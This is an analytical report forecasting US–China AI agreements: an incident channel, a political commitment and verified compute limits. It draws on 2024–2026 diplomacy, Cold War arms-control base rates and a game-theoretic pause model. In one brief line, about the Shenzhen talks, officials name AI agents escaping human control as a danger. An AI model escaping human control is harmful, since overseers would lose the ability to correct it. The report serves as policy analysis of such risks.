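Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Geneva meeting as setting up the dialogue. The meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, with officials who specialized in AI safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America led for China, which suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the overall relationship. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American controls on chip exports.

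The two governments agreed that August to hold a second round, but did not do so before Biden left office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, a year and a day after their Woodside meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was a single sentence and included no way to verify compliance. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had confirmed that AI should not make such decisions on its own.

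Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for over a year Washington showed little interest in restarting the talks.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed on a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua. The White House had not yet formally announced it, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had both talked about it on television. Bessent described a protocol on best practices that would keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less enthusiastic and said it was hard to agree on guardrails while competing.

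In July officials were planning AI talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met on schedule in New York on 20 September for trade consultations and also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times. That description doesn't count the Geneva talks, and it shows that the subject had moved from diplomats and security officials to the people who negotiate tariffs.

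The Americans came to the talks with a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two sides would meet again in Shenzhen in November and set up an emergency line. One danger they had in mind was AI agents that escape human control, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報.

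Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas at the Washington summit of 23–25 September. The two governments published separate texts, and the passages on AI are nearly the same but differ in two places.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
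| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one, for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one, for "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but Xinhua's version of the outcomes uses "AI" throughout. The difference in dates could matter in writing a forecasting question, because an exchange in October would have met the American wording but not the Chinese.

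Neither text defines an incident or gives the channel a legal form. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also want different things from the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". When asked on 28 September whether the dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

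According to the Chinese account of the summit, the two militaries would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That negotiation is separate, but it would be the one most closely related to the AI channel if an incident involved weapons.

### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue in Shenzhen would include sharing methods of testing models and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November.

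There is no public confirmation that officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue. Bessent's account of the trip, in AsiaOne, includes the understanding on humans and military AI but no mention of a session or of progress on the channel. The Chinese foreign ministry's record of the presidents' meeting also describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

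The lack of an announcement about AI suggests that no full session took place, and that the two sides either postponed it or made it part of the summit. In September, Chinese state media reported the AI talks within a day. The Chinese commerce ministry also announced that another new body, the Board of Trade, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Officials may still have met without announcing it, or both governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

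The one reported result, the understanding on military AI, is also less definite than it first appears. In one interview Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should start without a human. An AI system that chose targets within an operation a general had approved would violate the first version but might satisfy the third. In the Chinese account, Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is a wish for the technology in general rather than a promise about military operations.

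### Which dates have passed

The AI talks have no single position on the five-date clock, because the subjects have moved at different speeds.

| Date | Incident channel | Humans in military decisions | Limits on models or compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | Passed, by 20 September 2026 | Passed, date not public | No public proposal between the governments |
| Agreement to talk | Passed, 25 September 2026 | Passed | No; the dialogue covers only "risks and benefits" |
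| First session | 20 September 2026, if the New York talks count | Presidents' meeting, 19 November 2026 | No |
| Signature | No | Announced by Bessent on 20 November, with no signed text | No |
| Entry into force | No | Does not apply to a political commitment | No |

The best starting date for the channel is 20 September 2026, when officials discussed a specific American proposal in New York. Even that date is generous, because they met as trade negotiators and AI was one item on their agenda. The May 2024 meeting in Geneva would be a poor starting date because the delegations exchanged views without a text, different agencies led them, and counting from then would add 28 months in which the two governments were mostly not talking. Talks on limiting compute or models have not started, so a forecaster has to estimate the wait for a first session as well as the length of the talks.

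The US and China have started AI talks fairly quickly once their leaders agreed to hold them. The Geneva talks began six months after the Woodside summit, and the New York talks began four months after the Beijing summit. The SALT I talks took sixteen and a half months to begin. But only one formal session followed the Woodside agreement, and so far there is only one confirmed set of talks after the Beijing agreement.

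### Speed, legal form and durability

Four of the six older deals were released at a meeting between the two presidents or announced at one before they were signed. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, so the AI talks have enough deadlines. A summit every few months may make delay easier, since either government can leave an unfinished item for the next one. Soviet and American leaders usually met a year or more apart, so their negotiators had more reason to finish.

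None of the six deals went to the Senate for a two-thirds vote, and three were political commitments, so the record is a fair guide to how long an incident channel or a joint promise would take. It is of very little use for estimating how long a cap on compute would take, because none of these deals limited a military technology or gave one government's inspectors access to the other's facilities. The nearest precedent for access is a 2022 arrangement that let American regulators inspect the Chinese and Hong Kong firms that audit companies listed in New York. The regulators had asked for access for more than a decade, and got it only after Congress threatened to expel the companies from American exchanges.

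Most of the agreements still formally exist, but they have worked less well in practice. China has been in the WTO for almost 25 years, and many other governments have a stake in its membership. The maritime agreement and the 2014 memoranda remain in place, but dangerous encounters have continued. A new president withdrew American support for the climate targets within three years, and the commitment on hacking probably lasted about as long. A promise that depends on Trump is therefore vulnerable when his term ends in January 2029.

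Beijing has at some point suspended talks or meetings connected with five of the seven subjects, counting the six deals and the nuclear talks. In four of the five, the cause was unrelated to the subject. The WTO talks stopped over the Belgrade bombing, the climate talks and maritime meetings over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan. The pauses lasted about four months for the WTO, three for climate and twenty for maritime safety, and the formal nuclear round has never been rescheduled. Washington has also linked talks to other disputes, but it has more often responded to a dispute by adding sanctions or tariffs than by canceling meetings.

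The AI dialogue has so far got through one such test. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, and Xi met Trump anyway. But the dialogue began inside trade consultations and could suffer if they fail. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and the changed politics in Washington as threats to it. Going by what happened in 2024, a large arms sale to Taiwan would be at least as dangerous to the talks.

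## Do the Cold War timelines transfer to AI?

Applying these base rates to AI assumes that Washington and Beijing would bargain over it roughly as Washington and Moscow bargained over missiles. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, argued that the nuclear record was the best available guide. The superpowers were racing to build weapons that could destroy them both, yet they found shared interests, such as keeping those weapons from other countries and terrorists. Kissinger and Allison saw the United States and China as the only two AI superpowers and thought they had a brief chance to do something similar.

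They also listed three differences: private companies lead AI development, there is little to count, and the technology moves too fast for long negotiations. Several other differences would slow negotiations over a compute limit but hardly affect those over an incident channel.

### Unequal positions

The side that is behind usually refuses a freeze that would preserve the gap, as the Soviet Union did in 1964. China has taken a similar position on nuclear weapons. Wu Riqiang notes in *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* (2021) that China declined to join US–Russian talks because its arsenal was so much smaller, and wanted the two larger powers to cut first.

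A cap on the most advanced AI would keep China behind the United States, while a cap that let China catch up would end the American lead. Some American proposals are openly one-sided. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that put "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The opening offers in the START talks were just as one-sided, and those talks took nine years.

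If the US and China are unequal in AI, any limit on models or compute should take longer to agree. The evidence is fairly strong, because the same pattern appears in SALT I, the INF talks and China's own nuclear policy. The Moscow Treaty is the main exception, but each side was largely making cuts it had already planned. Inequality should delay an incident channel much less, since the Soviet Union agreed to the Hotline in 1963, when it was far behind in missiles.

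### Private companies

Governments owned the missiles and warheads of the Cold War, but companies develop the leading AI models. A government that signed a compute cap would have to impose it on firms that compete with each other and guard their designs. The US government faced a small version of this problem in 1987, when it realized that Soviet inspectors might visit American companies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, report that industry also pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets.

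Governments still have power over private AI companies. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to restrict foreign access to two of its most capable models, and the company responded by withdrawing the one that was public. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a setback to stable AI governance, but it shows that Washington can act within days when it wants to. Ongoing inspections of many companies would be harder, because Congress would probably have to pass a law.

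This difference should lengthen the estimate for a compute cap, probably adding more time between signature and entry into force than before signature. The evidence is moderate, because the chemical weapons talks involved many governments and no one has tried to inspect AI companies under a treaty. The delay should be small for an incident channel, though the two governments would depend on companies to report many incidents.

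### What inspectors could count

Nuclear negotiators could count silos, missiles and bombers. Kissinger and Allison saw nothing comparable to count in AI, where the main advances are ideas and outsiders can hardly observe what a laboratory is using.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that counting weapons is only part of the problem. A government could prove it was keeping almost any agreement by letting its rival's inspectors go everywhere, but it refuses because the inspectors would also find its weaknesses. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces. For many weapons, no amount of inspection meets both conditions. In their formal model, if inspections revealed only whether each side was complying, two rivals could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

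Coe and Vaynman's historical cases mostly fit their argument. In 1922 and 1930 the naval powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to follow. They failed to limit aircraft because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to military ones, and because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poor its defenses were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors even after it had suspended its banned programs, because it thought the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Washington took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. SALT I is a weaker case. Coe and Vaynman argue that a freeze failed in 1964 but succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by 1972, so either change could explain the agreement.

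Vaynman and Volpe applied this reasoning to 24 military technologies, looking at how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian uses and how widely each technology had spread through the armed forces and the economy. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, they see many other secrets. Governments reached almost no agreements on technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons and, from the 1970s, military space systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into this "dead zone". They suggest limiting what governments do with AI instead of what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done.

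The strongest reply is that an agreement could control chips instead of software. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Most would register where advanced chips are and send inspectors to the data centers that hold them. Several would add tamper-proof cameras, or rerun some of a company's declared computing work to check its account. A handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the memory and machines needed to produce them, so governments could track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system could track new chips and large data centers, but would be weakest at detecting small hidden facilities.

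But they cover only whether the methods would work technically, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty objections that would probably take up much of a negotiation. Published proposals may still save some time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* notes that detailed methods can make discussion of agreements more concrete but might also help evaders.

Compute is probably easier to control than the "dead zone" suggests. In Vaynman and Volpe's nuclear case, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet governments accepted inspectors because such plants reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. A data center could reveal much more, since it might hold a bank's records, military software and a company's unreleased model. The two governments could perhaps limit the number of large data centers and check by satellite, as SALT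 I did with silos. A rule about what the chips may compute would need inspectors inside, and START I is the better guide to how long that takes. A limit on chips could also lose its value if developers learned to do more with fewer of them, much as counting missiles became less useful once each carried several warheads.

All this should considerably lengthen the estimate for a limit on how compute is used, but it gives no reason to do so for an incident channel or a promise about human control, which would not depend on inspectors. The Cold War evidence is good, but nobody has tested whether it applies to chips.

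### China and inspection

The Soviet Union was also very secretive when its talks with Washington began. According to Wu, the SALT I delegations worked entirely from American figures for Soviet forces. When an American general displayed a map of Soviet missile sites, a Soviet general took him aside and asked him not to show it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not cleared to see it. Moscow provided a simple set of figures in SALT II, and in the INF Treaty, 18 years after the first SALT session, it accepted inspectors on its missile sites.

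Wu, a security specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, thinks China should learn from this and become much more open. China could publish the approximate number of its warheads, name its nuclear missiles and announce most of its test launches. But Wu rejects inspections like those in the US–Russian treaties. China has relied on hiding and moving a small force, and inspectors could expose that force to attack.

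That objection applies less to AI, because a large data center is hard to hide and cannot be driven to another site. Coe and Vaynman's argument is more relevant. They expect inspection to be riskier for a secretive government, and riskier still where the armed forces run the sites. China's leading AI developers include Alibaba and Tencent, which are companies, so China might accept inspection of commercial sites even if it refused inspection of military ones. The Iraqi case also shows that a Chinese refusal to allow inspections would not prove China was cheating.

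China's attitude toward inspections should make us expect any agreement that requires them to take longer. The Soviet precedent is strong evidence that such attitudes change slowly. The evidence about China is thinner, since Wu is one scholar, writing about nuclear weapons in 2021. But American regulators waited more than a decade for access to Chinese audit firms, which also suggests slow change.

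### No shared near-disaster

The Cuban missile crisis probably sped up the Hotline agreement and the Limited Test Ban. Wu argues that the two superpowers came to see their common interests gradually, through crises, conversations and negotiations. Washington and Beijing have not come close to a catastrophe with AI, so they lack that kind of pressure to reach an agreement.

The United States and China have had a smaller scare. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for restarting government talks on AI, which Trump and Xi agreed to about five weeks later. But the danger was not shared equally, because Anthropic gave selected organizations access so that they could protect their systems, and none of them were Chinese.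 Anthropic also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Beijing could reasonably have seen the model as an American advantage as well as a common threat.

The lack of a crisis should lengthen the estimate somewhat, mainly for agreements that would require either side to give something up. The evidence for this is weak because so few crises led to agreements. A serious AI accident might lead to an incident channel within months, or it might stop the talks if one government blamed the other, so a forecast should allow for both.

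### Trade and the wider relationship

The United States and the Soviet Union traded little, while the American and Chinese economies depend heavily on each other. Because of trade, the American and Chinese governments meet often and have things to exchange, and trade brought AI onto the agenda in New York in September 2026. It also gives them more to disagree about. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want export controls kept out of the AI talks, but Chinese officials have complained about chip restrictions in such talks before. Trade could bring a small agreement sooner but make any longer negotiation more likely to be interrupted. The evidence for either effect is weak, and the two may roughly cancel out.

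Sokov argues that arms control cannot be separated from the rest of a relationship. The superpowers negotiated SALT I while Moscow was arming North Vietnam against American forces, but Sokov thinks Nixon deliberately limited the political effect of the war so that he could pursue better relations, including the talks. Sokov also says that governments do not need trust to start or finish a negotiation, since they want binding agreements with verification because they do not trust each other.

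The best counterargument is that arms control does not always need good relations. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on security policy, looks beyond the US–Russian cases and concludes that agreements are possible in both tense and calm times. Sokov partly agrees, because leaders can decide to continue talks during a crisis. A new crisis over Taiwan would therefore be a reason for forecasters to lengthen the estimate, but distrust between Washington and Beijing would not, since the Soviet cases already include plenty of it.

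Sokov's last condition may matter more for AI. In the Cold War, both sides expected their rivalry to last for decades and wanted to make it safer. Sokov thinks that Russia and the West now each believe they can win the conflict soon, which leaves little interest in limits. A government that expected to win the AI race within a few years might also see no point in negotiating. This is an analogy, since Sokov was not writing about AI, but that expectation would lengthen the estimate for limits on models more than anything else in the political relationship.

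### Leaders' control

In Wu's account, American and Soviet leaders usually settled the outline of an agreement and left the details to their delegations. Trump and Xi are doing something similar. Xi also faces little open opposition and has no term limit, so he could make a concession quickly if he wanted to.

A leader's strong personal control should shorten the time to a political commitment, and the quick cuts to short-range weapons in 1991 support this fairly well. It saves much less time on a detailed treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev settled most of START I's numbers years before their delegations finished the text.

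Agreements that depend on leaders are also more affected by a change of leader. In the United States, such a change usually means a delay of about half a year for a policy review, but a new leader can also help. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, uncertainty caused by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible. Gorbachev's arrival is one example. Forecasts that extend past the end of Trump's term should therefore cover a wider range of dates, rather than shift earlier or later.

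### How fast the technology moves

Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before governments built AI into their defenses. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, analyzes the problem of speed more precisely. The paper models a pause in which two countries stop improving their most advanced AI, continue safety research and monitor each other.

In the main example, the leader is six months ahead. If it stopped and its rival secretly carried on, the rival would need 12 months to catch up, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and would have less left to learn as the gap closed. The leader would have those 12 months to detect the secret program and restart its own.

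A pause does not stop either country from building data centers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret program that began later would have more chips. If both countries kept to the pause for a year, the rival could then catch up in 8.6 months through a secret program. After two years, it could catch up in 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries would be the same as when the pause began.

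Gan then works out whether both countries would keep the pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in a race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of detection reaches 32 percent, which is (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1). That chance depends on how intensively the countries monitor each other:

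Chance of detection = 1 − e^(−m × w)

Here m is the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a secret program, and w is the number of months available to respond. Without monitoring, a pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race. Monitoring reduces that advantage by 27 × m, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about one detection every 18 months. At that level, the chance of detection reaches the 32 percent needed to prevent cheating only if w is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of pausing, w falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to prevent cheating outweighs the pause's advantage over a race.

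The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
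| The rival has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never supportable |
| The two are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The payoffs and monitoring costs in Gan's model are illustrative, not estimates. The model assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm, that the leader can restart immediately, and that being overtaken means losing an important advantage. It leaves out the security cost of letting inspectors in, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle, so the 19 months may be too optimistic. However, Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier.

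The model's 19 months start when the pause does, so they don't limit how long countries can spend negotiating it. Slow talks could still make the terms obsolete. The seven weapons treaties took a median of 30 months to sign, and at Gan's growth rate compute would increase 32-fold in that time, so terms that made sense at the first session might be useless by the signing. If the countries did agree to a pause, and negotiating a replacement took as long as New START, nearly 11 months, those talks would have to open by about the eighth month of the pause. Gan contrasts the 19 months with a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a five-year US–China pause.

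Equality may make it easier for two countries to agree on a common limit, but in the model it also gives each country less time to respond if the other breaks the limit.

Fast AI progress makes a very long negotiation less likely to end in the agreement the two sides set out to reach, and it doesn't make diplomats work faster. Forecasters should therefore shift some probability from a broad agreement signed after five or more years to a narrower agreement or none. The shift should be modest, because the evidence is one model with invented payoffs and the experience of SALT II. The best reply to Kissinger and Allison is that negotiators don't have to solve everything at once. An AI agreement could leave the hardest questions for later, as the Interim Agreement of 1972 did, and include review dates and monitoring that becomes stricter as compute grows.

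### An exchange instead of a negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. They think the dialogue should not aim at arms control, and neither side would adopt a measure in return for a concession. As an example, they cite the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi about human control of nuclear weapons. In their view, each government already wanted that policy for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and how to announce it.

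They also think the analyst Paul Triolo's proposal is too ambitious for the next phase. Triolo proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. Such limits could come later, once regular contact had restored some trust. Here they differ most from Sokov, who thinks governments don't need to trust each other at any stage.

Their argument is strongest as a prediction about the next year or two. The official talks of 2024 and 2026 have produced little text. But two months after their article appeared, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel, which is a step toward Triolo's mechanism. Exchanging best practices also does little to reduce competition. In Gan's model, both countries race if they have no agreement, even though each would be better off if both paused.

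If the US–China dialogue develops into an exchange of information, as MacCarthy and Schonander predict, the Cold War timelines would not apply, because there would be no text to sign. The closer comparison would be the US–Russian strategic stability dialogue after 2010, in which the two sides met for years without reaching a treaty.

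## A worked forecast for three kinds of US–China AI agreement

An exchange of views produces no text, so a forecast has to include the chance that the dialogue becomes a negotiation. A forecaster working on 5 December 2026 could estimate each kind of agreement in the same six steps:

1. State the question so that two people who disagree about the talks would still agree on the answer.
2. Choose the matching past cases, time them and the AI talks by the same rule, and take the median and range.
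3. Count the share of those cases that finished in the time available.
4. Multiply by the chance that serious talks take place and the chance that they succeed.
5. Allow for ratification or, for a channel, the time needed to set it up.
6. Adjust for what is different about AI and China.

Some inputs are counts that anyone could reproduce from the same list of cases, while others are judgments that another forecaster could reasonably make differently. Trump leaves office in January 2029, so a forecast for the end of 2030 must also allow for a new president. For each of the two lesser agreements, the forecast assumes, as a judgment, a one-in-five chance that the next administration will complete it if this one does not.

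### A functioning incident channel

The question could read: "Have the United States and China each named an office to send and receive warnings about AI incidents, and has either government said publicly that the line is open?" The September agreement to establish a channel would not be enough for a yes. Neither would the planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which is easy to confuse with that agreement.

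The question also needs a rule for what evidence will settle it. A similar question on Mantic, a forecasting site, relies on the two governments' official websites and, if there is a dispute, on reports by at least two major international news agencies.

The closest past cases are the 1963 Hotline (6 months), Incidents at Sea (7 to 8), the Risk Reduction Centers (8), the Hotline fax link (11) and the 1971 agreements on accidents and the Hotline (22 at most). The median time to agreement was 8 months. The comparable starting point for an AI channel is 20 September 2026, when officials discussed the American proposal in New York, so a typical case would reach agreement in May 2027. Setting up the channel would take more time after that. Six months is a reasonable allowance, given how soon the Hotline and the Risk Reduction Centers opened after they were agreed. For the channel to open by the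 end of 2027, the two countries would have to agree on it within about nine months of the New York talks. Three of the five past cases reached agreement that quickly.

Six agreements of this kind worked and two did not, a success rate of six in eight. The six include the 1988 launch notification agreement, which is left out of the timing estimate because how long it took depends too much on the starting date chosen. The two that never worked are the ones Russia and the United States signed in 2000.

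| Step | Input | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious talks take place | Judged | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| They produce a working channel | Counted, 6 of 8 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Past cases that were quick enough | Counted | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Allowance for suspended talks | Judged | × 0.9 | × 0.9 | × 0.9 |
| Product | | 34% | 46% | 57% |
| Second attempt under a new president | Judged | – | – | + 9 points |
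| Forecast, rounded | | 35% | 45% | 65% |

The forecast is high because both presidents have endorsed the channel, but only one set of talks is confirmed, so it stops at 85 percent. It allows for suspensions because Beijing tends to stop talks over Taiwan and other disputes. A channel sets no limits and needs no inspectors or Senate vote, so the forecast needs no further adjustment for AI.

The first input, the chance of serious talks, affects the forecast most. If it were only 60 percent, the forecast for the end of 2028 would fall from 46 percent to 32 percent.

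### A political commitment on specific risks

Trump and Xi already have something that looks like a commitment, so the forecast question has to define what would count as new. It could read: "Since 5 December 2026, have the two governments published, jointly or in matching texts, a promise to do or not do something specific about a named AI risk?" The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons would have met this test at the time. The November 2026 understanding on military AI would not, because Bessent described it three different ways in an interview. Trump's other remark in Shenzhen would also fail. He told NBC that he and Xi favored "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

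The more a forecasting question requires of an agreement, the lower the probability. In the rationale on Mantic, vague safety language is much more likely than a joint document backed by cabinet-level officials or their deputies.

There are five fairly close cases, timed from when the two governments first discussed the subject:

- the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, 6 months from the Geneva talks
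- the climate targets, 9 months
- the Prevention of Nuclear War agreement, 13 months (it was binding, but it consisted of promises about behavior)
- the memoranda on military encounters, 17 months
- the commitment on commercial hacking, 26 months

The median is 13 months, which would be October 2027 if counted from 20 September 2026. Counted from the same date, three of the five would have finished by the end of 2027 and all five by the end of 2028.

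Washington and Beijing reached a deal on six of the seven subjects where their negotiating record is clearest, failing only in the nuclear talks. That is a success rate of 86 percent, but the list probably omits some failures, so 70 percent is a more cautious estimate.

| Step | Input | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious talks on a specific risk | Judged | 75% | 75% | 75% |
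| They produce a published promise | Counted at 86%, judged down | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Past cases that were quick enough | Counted | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Adjustment for AI and for leaders' control | Judged | × 1.1 | × 1.1 | × 1.1 |
| Product | | 35% | 58% | 58% |
| Second attempt under a new president | Judged | – | – | + 8 points |
| Forecast, rounded | | 35% | 60% | 65% |

The adjustment is upward because Trump and Xi meet often and can settle a promise themselves. It is small because a published text commits them to more than a remark in an interview does. The promise needs no ratification, so it would take effect on publication, if at all.

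### A verified, binding limit on frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The forecast question needs two parts. The first is whether the United States and China have signed a binding agreement that limits the training of frontier models, or the compute used for it, and lets each side check compliance inside the other's territory. The second is whether that agreement is in force.

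The four weapons treaties whose talks began before 1992 are the best match because their negotiators had no earlier text with inspections to build on. They were signed between 30 and 109 months after talks began, with a median of about 76. For a US–China agreement, the months would be counted from the first session on limits. The two governments have not held one, so the forecaster has to estimate the chance that they will.

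A fair estimate seems to be a 10 percent chance that such talks open in 2027 and a 25 percent chance that they open by the end of 2029. There is no public proposal between the governments, and Trump said on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of AI. The estimate is no lower than this because AI is advancing quickly and the next president may think differently.

If the talks open, a reasonable estimate of their chance of success is about 60 percent, close to the share of past negotiations that led to a signed treaty.

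None of the four treaties took less than 30 months. With no other information, a fifth negotiation is as likely to be the shortest of the five as to hold any other rank, so it has a one-in-five chance of taking less than 30 months. Talks that opened in 2027 would have an average of 18 months before the end of 2028, which lowers the chance to about 10 percent. Talks that opened from 2027 to 2029 would have an average of 30 months before the end of 2030, so their chance stays at 20 percent.

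| Step | Input | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on limits open early enough | Judged | 10% | 25% |
| They lead to a signature | Counted, rounded | 60% | 60% |
| They are quick enough | Counted, then judged for 2028 | 10% | 20% |
| Product | | 0.6% | 3% |
| Adjustment for verification, inequality and companies | Judged | cut by a third | cut by a third |
| Emergency deal after an AI disaster | Judged | + 1 point | + 3 points |
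| Signed | | about 1% | 5% |
| In force | Judged | under 1% | 2% |

The emergency path needs a separate forecast because none of the four treaties began with a disaster that both governments feared. An emergency deal might be crude, and its inspections might come later.

The last row starts from the base rate, which is that 57 percent of agreements took effect by the end of the year after signature. An agreement signed in 2030 would have less time, so 40 percent of those signed taking effect in time seems about right. The forecast for the end of 2027 is under 1 percent for both signature and entry into force.

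Even if talks were certain to start in mid-2027, the same method would give only about a 15 percent chance of signature by the end of 2030, before any adjustment. The low figures therefore do not depend mainly on the chance that talks open. A much higher forecast would need a reason to expect this negotiation to be faster than SALT I.

### Published forecasts and plans

Most published forecasts are for the third kind of agreement. In June 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 9 percent chance, based on 49 forecasters, that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That is well above this report's estimate of 1 percent, but the question's title doesn't mention verification or legal force. An unverified promise by the two presidents to slow down might therefore count, and including such promises would raise this report's estimate to perhaps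 4 or 5 percent. The Metaculus figure predates the September and November summits, neither of which led to talks on limits. For the looser question, 5 to 9 percent is a reasonable range.

Older Metaculus questions covered any treaty that "controls or monitors" AI development. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 26 percent chance that both countries would sign one by 2030, down from 35 percent in January 2025 on *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, which then had only 19 forecasters. They gave a 16 percent chance that both would be party to one, down from 20 percent in October 2024 on *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty*. These forecasts are out of date, and they were for a much easier target, since a multilateral treaty with light monitoring could qualify. Forecasters also doubted that hard limits would come soon. In June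 2026 they gave only a 40 percent chance that the United States would restrict compute capacity before 2050.

A 2023 estimate, which used Guest's four-year figure, gave at least a 40 percent chance that there was enough time to put an agreement on AI training in place before it stopped being useful. It did not estimate how likely the governments were to agree. It gave a 60 percent chance that policy elites would be alarmed enough by 2026 to consider extreme measures. On that schedule, the agreement would come around 2030, and inspections would be working within a year after that. The estimate also relied on a review of forecasts in which the median date for AI that transforms the economy was 2045. That now looks late, and an earlier date would leave less time.

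In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Their deal therefore has to be in place by about 2029. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes the deal as a "verified slowdown", in which AI companies would be open about everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

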